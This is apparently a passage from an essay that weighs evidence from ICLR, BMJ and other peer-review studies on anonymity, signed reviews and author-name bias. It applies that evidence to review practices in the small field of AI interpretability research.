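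ICLR, a machine learning conference, showed authors' names to reviewers until 2017 and hid them from 2018. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) found that scores then fell significantly for the third of papers with the most-cited authors and did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptance rates hardly changed, probably because most of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. Reviewers also disagreed with each other more once the names were hidden, so some of their earlier agreement may have come from shared deference to authors' reputations.

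Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that hiding authors' names improved the decisions. But Sun and colleagues offer another explanation, which matters for exploratory work. Reviewers may have become harsher on novel papers, which often take longer to attract citations, perhaps because well-known authors could no longer rely on their reputations to get risky ideas considered. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

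Hiding authors' names is also only partly effective. In an anonymous survey by Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) at two computer-science conferences, more than a third of reviewers admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. They also describe an earlier study of three conferences that asked reviewers to guess the authors. Most made no guess, but 72–85% of the reviews with a guess got at least one author right. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) still strongly recommends the practice because it adds little burden. Even partial anonymity leaves many reviewers not knowing who wrote a paper and others only guessing.

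### From general medicine to a small field

The BMJ could cope with a higher refusal rate because general medicine has so many potential reviewers. At the rates in the 1999 trial, an editor who needs two reports must invite 2.6 people on average if reviewers stay anonymous and 3.1 if they sign, so signing adds little work. But if only three people understand a new interpretability method and have no ties to its authors, and each decides independently at the same rates, the chance of failing to get two reports rises from 13% to 28% if they must sign. Interpretability has grown a great deal since Anthropic counted about 50 full-time positions in 2024, but the pool for any one specialised paper is probably still small.

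In psychiatry, the reviewers who refused wrote the weakest reviews, but interpretability may lose good reviewers. A capable junior researcher who has found a serious flaw in a paper from a laboratory where they hope to work has a reason to decline, or to sign a gentler review. The medical trials were unlikely to detect this, because few BMJ reviewers can have wanted a job with the authors they were reviewing. The BMJ also ran a confidential system for reporting harm caused by open review, and received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues suggest that the size of the field helped, because feuds are less likely in general medicine than in a smaller research community. They and the 1999 team urged specialist journals to run their own trials.

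*The academic impact of Open Science* describes a computer simulation in which naming reviewers made reviews worse when the reviewers competed with each other and were highly conscious of status. The simulation's creators call it highly hypothetical, and most trials with real reviewers suggest the opposite. Still, interpretability resembles the simulated conditions more than general medicine does.

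If signing makes reviewers more lenient, as the psychiatry trial suggests, signed praise is weaker evidence than anonymous praise, while a signed objection is stronger evidence than an anonymous one because the reviewer had a reason to leave it out. This is a reason to take Nanda's disagreement about rare features and Jermyn's mismatched numbers on Anthropic's pages seriously, and to discount some of the compliments there.

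The medical trials also give a reason not to let authors select their reviewers. In both BMJ trials, authors gave clearly lower marks to reviews that recommended rejecting their paper, although they did not yet know the journal's decision. Editors in the 1999 trial did not mark such reviews lower. A laboratory that invites commentators in good faith, based on how useful their past comments seemed, could still come to favour people who agree with it.

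The results on publishing anonymous reports apply better to interpretability. Most of the danger in a small field comes from attaching a name to a criticism, and the Elsevier pilot found no serious harm when referees could withhold their names. Anonymity protects referees less in interpretability than it did at Elsevier, though. According to *Peer Review and Its Discontents*, researchers in niche fields usually all know one another and what their colleagues are working on. A distinctive objection might identify its author, even without a leak like the one at ICLR.

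The effect of authors' names is the most worrying for interpretability. Huber and colleagues found a large halo effect among anonymous reviewers with nothing to gain. Commentators who sign their comments on a laboratory's paper are probably subject to the same effect and also have an incentive to be favorable. No one has measured the combined effect. It should be greatest for exploratory claims, where the evidence is open to interpretation, and smallest for replications, where the output of someone else's code does not depend on the original authors' reputation.

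Hiding the authors' names would be a partial remedy at best, since specialists can often tell whose work they are reading, as Rigg did at ICLR. For exploratory papers, it would also withhold relevant information from reviewers. If part of the evidence is the authors' own judgement of what they saw, as Olah and Jermyn argue, then the authors' past reliability matters. The Nobel experiment suggests that reviewers give such information far too much weight, but not that they should ignore it.

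The medical trials all measured how openness affects reviewers, such as how long they take and how well editors rate their work, but none measured whether it helps readers. A finding of no difference in quality is therefore evidence against the claim that publicity makes reviewers better, but not against the claim that publishing reports helps readers. Even if every published report were identical to its confidential version, readers would still learn what a competent sceptic doubted.
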